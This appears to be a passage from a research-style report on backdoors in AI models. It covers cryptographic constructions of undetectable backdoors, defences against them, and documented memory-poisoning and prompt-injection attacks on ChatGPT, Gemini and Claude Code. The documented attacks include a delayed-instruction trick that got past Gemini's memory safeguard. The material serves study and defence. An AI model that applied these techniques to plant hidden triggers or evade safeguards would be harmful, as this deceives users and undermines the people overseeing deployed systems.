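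A simpler backdoor in the same paper divides the input values into n groups. A secret list specifies whether the number of non-negative values in each group must be odd or even, and the backdoor activates when every group matches. A given input activates it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 128, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second for a century has about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a trigger. But anyone who inspects the network can read the secret list and use the backdoor. With the signature-based backdoor, inspection reveals only the public key, which can be used to recognise triggers but not to create them. Seeing a few triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider create others either, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

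An inspector with white-box access might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction is not designed to hide it. But even this inspector could not efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect a network against fine-tuning. The attacker adds one layer and rewrites the network so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves every weight unchanged. A user would presumably notice that training had no effect, so this method protects the backdoor but doesn't hide the tampering.

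A signature in the lowest bits of an image would not survive being photographed. An attacker would have to alter the image after it was captured, which is easier for an uploaded file than for a live video feed in a car. The paper notes that error-correcting codes can make the trigger tolerate some noise, but it includes no physical test.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

White-box undetectability is much stronger. It requires that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one even when the tester has every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The network computes

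h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker trains the same way on the same data but tampers with the random numbers. In outline, the attacker picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Because cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term in the sum changes sign, and the classifier returns the opposite label.

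To someone who doesn't know k, the gᵢ look like ordinary random draws. They cluster at evenly spaced points along the direction of k, but their overall spread is about the same as in any other direction, so a variance test such as spectral signatures doesn't detect the clustering. Telling these draws from ordinary ones means solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work had shown that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

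The backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone with a triggered input and its original can recover the key k by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples in the same model that are at least as strong as the attacker's, so the key gives the attacker little advantage.

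A client could try to counter the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes far more work than the training. The proof also doesn't help a client who relies on the supplier to design the training.

A second version of the attack works on random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. Its security depends on the assumed difficulty of a different problem, sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint signal confined to a few of many variables.

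### Whether the lattice assumption still holds

The Fourier-feature proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems can't be solved efficiently, even by a quantum computer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits an algebraic structure that designers build into some lattices to make encryption more efficient. The Fourier-feature proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure.

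The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The assumption behind the backdoor therefore still stands as of early December 2026.

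Even on structured lattices, the new algorithm takes about n^(c log n) steps for lattices of fixed rank, where c is a constant and n measures the size of the structure. This number grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm would not formally contradict an assumption that rules out only efficient algorithms. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest current encryption standards. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

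The signature construction doesn't depend on lattices. If someone broke one signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another, as long as one-way functions exist. They can't exist if P equals NP, that is, if every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic puzzles. As Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP.

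### Deeper networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Their result depends on one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program while keeping its behaviour. If two programs give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

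A backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs, so this guarantee is not enough by itself. A standard cryptographic argument solves this by starting with a check that no input can pass. Suppose a generator stretches 128-bit strings into 256-bit ones, and the model checks whether part of its input, once stretched, equals a fixed string c. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a randomly chosen c is almost certainly not one of them. The model then behaves exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation makes the two look alike. Next, the attacker replaces c with the generator's output on a secret string. A secure generator's outputs look random, so no efficient test can detect the change, but the attacker can now pass the check by including the secret in the input.

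The theorem applies only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, since otherwise an obfuscated model would arouse suspicion. Nobody does this today because it is far too slow. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) estimates that running one of the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method is much faster but still infeasible, and it rests on less tested assumptions. For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide bits in ordinary wording, because text has no equivalent of a pixel's lowest bit.

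Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and hide their backdoor even from testers with unlimited computing power. Their proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers that compresses n inputs to m values and never changes during training.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

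The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. For any input x, the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. If the layer compresses n inputs to m values, the distance d between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n). For 100,000 inputs and 1,000 values, d is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the earlier limit applies and a test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most 15% of backdoored models.

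This backdoor makes different inputs look alike, which is the opposite of what most attacks on perception do. Adding z to an ordinary photograph changes each brightness value by one level out of 256, which a vision system should ignore anyway. The attack matters more where a difference of one unit is meaningful, as in a form that records how many previous convictions a person has.

Two papers from May 2026 study image models closer to those developers use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse-PCA approach to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence that the backdoors resist defences as experimental. *Backdoor Channels* also discusses an earlier attack that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient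 search can find an input that activates that backdoor, even with white-box access, but the attack doesn't fully hide that someone has altered the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes limit a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one. The 2022 paper includes one such defence, which runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the trigger moves the input by a distance of 0.1s. The trigger can then change the average by at most 0.08, whatever the attacker did to the model. If the trigger moves the input by 4s, the limit rises to 1.9 out of a possible 2, which is almost no protection. The defender therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and adding enough noise to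 protect against a large one may make the model useless on clean inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors by relying on a pattern in the correct answers. The attacker can alter the model but not the facts it is meant to predict. A simplified case shows the method. Let each input be a string of bits, and let the correct answer f(x) depend on whether certain of those bits contain an odd or even number of ones. For any string r,

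f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r),

where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Instead of giving the model x, which may contain a trigger, the defender picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and adds the answers. Each of these two inputs is completely random when taken alone, so the attacker can't arrange for the trigger to be in it.

If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the procedure five times with new random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in 12,000. This bound holds for every x, including inputs that would have set off the backdoor.

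The paper proves results of this kind for correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. In another case, where a few simple wave-like patterns account for much of the correct answer, the defender can clean the whole model at once by measuring those patterns. Each measurement is an average over many random inputs. If the answers are −1 or 1 and a backdoor changes one answer in a million, it can shift the average by at most two millionths. A new model built from the measured patterns therefore does not contain the backdoor.

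All of these methods need only black-box access, and they work even on backdoors that no test can detect. But they work only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Whether a street scene contains a pedestrian is not close to any simple polynomial in the pixel values, and adding a random image to the scene produces noise that a vision model was never trained to label. The theorems therefore do not provide a direct way to remove a backdoor from a car's perception module.

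### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes detection as a game. An attacker takes a function and changes its output on a trigger while leaving its output the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. A runtime monitor has a similar task, because it must judge one input at a time.

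The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is chosen at random, so the attack has to work for most possible triggers. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick an input whose correct output nobody could predict from the rest of the function. The altered function must also belong to the same class as the original, such as decision trees below a certain size.

If functions in the class are easy to learn from examples, the defender can win as follows:

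1. Pick many random inputs and record the suspect function's outputs.
2. Train a fresh function on those examples.
3. Compare the two functions' outputs on the input in question, and raise an alarm if they differ.

If the attacker has changed one output in a million and the defender uses 10,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that none of the examples is affected. A fresh function trained on them then learns the original behaviour. Because the trigger was chosen at random, the fresh function probably gives the original output for the trigger too, and its disagreement with the backdoored function exposes the backdoor.

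Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, and a higher VC dimension favors the attacker. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide points on a page into two groups, it is 3.

Defence can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees. A tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests to reach an answer. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker generally needs a long series of tests that singles them out. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than 1% of random inputs go through 17 or more tests, so a defender can flag those inputs without having to learn the tree.

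Christiano and colleagues also prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can win against all circuits of moderate size. Such circuits can represent neural networks, so no efficient method could then protect every network that someone might construct. The proof does not settle whether networks produced by ordinary training are equally hard to defend.

### Which backdoors the proofs cover

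The signature theorem applies to any model, including classifiers already in use, so a buyer who can only send queries can't rule out a backdoor planted by the supplier. The theorems about white-box access cover far fewer systems, mainly networks with a fixed random layer or an obfuscated design. All these results treat a model as a fixed function. A recurrent network fits this description if the whole sequence of camera frames counts as one input, but an agent whose memory store changes between queries does not.

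The theorems also prove only that some undetectable backdoors exist. Most attacks in the experiments described earlier use poisoned examples to teach the model its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attacks to be detectable with white-box access, because they leave traces in the model's activations.

Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m examples installs the rule, then the training procedure is a way of learning that rule from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples drawn in the same way can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises the triggers. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that nobody can learn efficiently.

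Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With a key designed to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. No setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction.

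The theorem applies only when the defender already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an incident, so it doesn't show how to discover an unknown backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, as some clean-label attacks do, or those who write the rule directly into the weights, as Lazarus does.

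## What has been observed in deployed systems

Companies have tried to plant memories in other people's AI assistants, and researchers have planted them in several commercial products to show that it can be done. Neither group is confirmed to have caused harm. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker's backdoor in a deployed perception model.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

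In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described links they had seen in email traffic over 60 days. The links were attached to buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize a web page, followed by an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source in later conversations.

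The researchers counted 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into memory. The companies needed little skill because ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available. The toolmakers advertised these tools as a way to get cited more often by language models. In the broader usage described earlier, a memory like this is a backdoor because it has no effect until the user asks about the company's line of business.

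The study counts attempts. An attempt can change someone's decision only if the user clicks the link and the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. Microsoft gives no figures for these steps. It reports only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Measuring how much advice changed would require asking the same assistants the same questions with and without the planted memory. Pulipaka and colleagues did something close to this in the laboratory, but they used attack text refined for the purpose, so their success rates may not apply to marketing prompts.

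It is also hard to tell how common the practice is. A count of fifty distinct prompts does not show how many people they reached, and a search of email misses buttons on web pages that nobody emailed. Microsoft's count therefore does not establish its suggestion that the technique is "already widespread". Independent figures would be useful, because Microsoft sells both an assistant and the security software it recommends for finding these links.

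Microsoft's examples of damage, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a forgotten click, are hypothetical. But OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the finding as an incident with realised harm because Microsoft had tracked real attempts. Estimates of harm based on counting database entries would therefore include it. The entry's text, which is labelled "AI generated", also puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing prompts with companies.

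### Other attempts in public view

*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills for the agent OpenClaw, judged 49 of them (1.9%) likely to be malicious. Most of the 49 would expose sensitive information, but the audit also names one that would write content chosen by the attacker into the agent's memory. The audit is based on reading the skills, so it doesn't show how many people they harmed.

Google searched the open web for instructions planted to target any AI system that reads a page. The search used a repository that collects two to three billion pages a month and excluded social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most of the instructions seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing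 pranks. Some pages contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought such simple commands unlikely to work. The search covered prompt injections in general, and a search of public pages can't find instructions in private emails or shared documents.

The trade-press article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), which draws on interviews with specialists, also reported in November that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most known cases were researchers' demonstrations.

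### Planted memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that outsiders could write to ChatGPT's memory. In *ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, he described trying to do this through a document in a connected online drive, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. The web page failed at first, then worked a few times after he changed his approach. He could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. OpenAI closed his report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

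In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a demonstration with a more serious effect. A memory planted by a web page made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server. This continued in later conversations unrelated to the page. OpenAI fixed the app that September, but Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the fix closed only the channel through which the data left, so web pages and documents could still write memories.

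The security company Tenable found another way for outside content to write to ChatGPT's memory, through its web search, and contacted OpenAI in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists no fix. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on the public version of ChatGPT showed that outside content could still write to its memory in 2026.

Google had trained Gemini to resist document instructions that told it to change its saved memories of the user. Rehberger got around this with a document whose instruction took effect only after the user's next ordinary reply, so the change looked like the user's own request. Gemini saved that its user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reports no fix but notes that Google's product team might still make one.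 Dash and colleagues later measured the same trick on OpenClaw.

Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it argued that an attacker would first have to trick someone into summarising a malicious document, and that memory had only a limited effect on a session. Rehberger replied that the effect on one person could still be significant. He acknowledged that Gemini shows a notice whenever it saves a memory, but expected many users to ignore it. Google's second argument depends on what the assistant can do, since a false payment address in the memory of an agent that pays invoices could matter far more than a false age in a chatbot's.

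Another team attacked Gemini's web and mobile assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) reproduces the team's summary, which lists 14 working scenarios in five classes, one of which is permanent memory poisoning. Such demonstrations prove that a product had a weakness when the researchers tested it, but they don't give a success rate or show that criminals had found it.

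### MemoryTrap on Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco planted memories in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a method they called MemoryTrap. The user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source, and the agent offers to install the packages the project needs. If the user approves, a script in one of the packages rewrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changes settings so the planted text returns with each new request, even after a restart.

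In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, where they had the same authority as the developer's instructions. Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless rule to start each reply with a fixed phrase, and the agent followed it every time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended a source file that other people could read, argued against the safer options and gave no warning. The first rule was an ordinary planted instruction because it applied to every reply. The security advice is closer to a backdoor, since it affects only questions on certain subjects.

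Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that the agent by design trusts the machine's user and any script running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable with regard to how the attacker gets access, since a script with those permissions could already have stolen or deleted the user's files. But the memory made the attack's effects harder to notice and longer-lasting, because the user would keep receiving bad advice from a tool that seemed to work normally.

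The fix is also narrow. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team calls it the right fix for the path they found, but asks how many other agents still trust whatever is in their memory. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, another account of Idan Habler's work, reports his warning that one poisoned entry can pass to other users and to helper agents that share the same context. Neither article measures how often that happens.

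### Why no backdoor has turned up in perception

Attackers tamper with shared models, but the confirmed cases involve ordinary malicious code. Some model file formats can contain a program that runs when someone loads the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four real malware samples in shared models, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, removed that one within two days. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that a scan of 77,974 Hugging Face models flagged 23 as suspicious.

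These scanners check what a file does to the computer, so they can't detect a learned backdoor, which changes only the model's answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a safer file format can block hidden code but does not address malicious behaviour the model has learned. The scans show that some people are willing to tamper with models, but not how many models have backdoors.

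Backdoors in perception may be rare. An attacker would have to get people to use a tampered model, guess how they will adapt it and then put the trigger in front of the right camera. Malicious code in a model file works immediately on everyone who loads it, and a marketing link costs almost nothing, so an attacker who wants money has little reason to choose a perception backdoor. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its Lazarus technique either.

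The other possibility is that backdoors exist and nobody has noticed them. Help Net Security reports that two standard detectors rated all six BadBone models clean. A car's owner who saw it misread one sign would probably assume it was an ordinary error. Few people are looking for backdoors. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes a lack of research on the vulnerabilities of deployed models and low awareness of the subject among practitioners.

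If 100 backdoors existed and each had a 1% chance of being discovered, there would still be a 37% chance that none had been discovered. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Planted memories are easier to detect because they are written in plain words, and Microsoft found dozens of attempts to plant them in two months of email. For cars and robots, it still seems more likely that backdoors are rare than that many have gone unnoticed, because attackers have many easier options. But this is a judgement about attackers' motives, and the public record would look the same if a few dormant backdoors existed.

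### What an investigator would need

Suppose a car drives past a stop sign with a sticker on it. The car's maker bought the sign detector from a supplier, which had adapted a public encoder. The maker could search the training data for other signs with the same sticker, or compare the encoder with its original weights, but makers often have neither. Reese and colleagues designed the TrojAI programme around this situation, in which organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

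The maker also needs examples of the trigger to set a monitor's threshold or test whether a repair has worked. Here the sticker is the only candidate, and it may be gone before anyone inspects the junction. Engineers might still be able to test whether it was a trigger, but only if the car saved the raw camera frames, the exact version of the model and any recurrent state carried over from earlier frames. They could then replay the approach with the sticker edited out. If the detector read the sign correctly without it, they would have found a trigger. They would still have to rule out a natural backdoor, for example by running the same frames through a detector with a different origin.

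An agent's failure can be even harder to trace because it may happen long after the attack. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told O'Flaherty that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that does not involve the attacker. A log of the agent's actions would not show the cause unless it also recorded which memories the agent retrieved and where each one came from.

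### Two calculations

An operator without any of this evidence can still test the model on random inputs. If a trigger is present in a share p of inputs, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger in one input per million and 100,000 tests, this is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

so the tests miss it about 90% of the time. It would take about three million tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger even once. Even then, the one triggered error would be lost among the model's ordinary mistakes. If the attacker has invented a pattern that never occurs in ordinary data, p is zero and random testing will not find it at all.

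A trigger that testers rarely encounter can appear often across a fleet of cars. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day with one camera running at 30 frames per second, they process 108 million frames a day. A trigger present in one frame per million would appear in about 108 of those frames.

The other calculation concerns screening. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of backdoored models it flags) and a its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

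sπ / (sπ + a(1 − π)).

The table applies this to a million models, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

About half the models in the TrojAI programme had backdoors, as in the first row. In a repository where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be false. For half its alarms to be correct there, its false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. A second detector with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first detector's, since about 27% of the models flagged by both would then have backdoors. However, a natural backdoor could easily cause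 the same error in both.

Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, so the third row is only an illustration. Detectors' error rates outside the laboratory are not much better known. In IT Pro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's announcement advised using AI agents to audit model weights but gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. Zeng and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates, but for small sets of models that they had edited themselves.

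### Official guidance on provenance

Because tests of a finished model are inconclusive, official advice also covers provenance, the record of where a model came from and who has changed it. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025) mainly provides a shared vocabulary. According to the OECD's policy catalogue, it covers poisoning, supply-chain attacks and the security of agents, and describes countermeasures for each kind of attack and their limits. It was published before most of the experiments on agents' memories.

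In the TrojAI report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before critical use. They recommend combining provenance checks, careful data sourcing, input filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. They concede that no organisation can fully vet all the public datasets and pre-trained models it relies on.

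Microsoft gave more specific advice after Lazarus. It recommends that operators compare every version of a model with its declared base model, before deployment and again after each update. In case the comparison misses something, it also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions, according to Help Net Security.

Similar advice now exists for memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes memory poisoning in its top ten risks for agents. Habler recommends that companies manage memories as strictly as passwords, with a recorded origin, an expiry date and explicit authorisation for each entry. Rehberger proposes a simpler measure, which is for the assistant to ask the user before it saves anything.

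Hugging Face has introduced model signing and automatic scanning, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that adoption remains limited and that there is no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms. A car maker that wants to trace an encoder back to its first training run may therefore have to write that requirement into its contract with each supplier.
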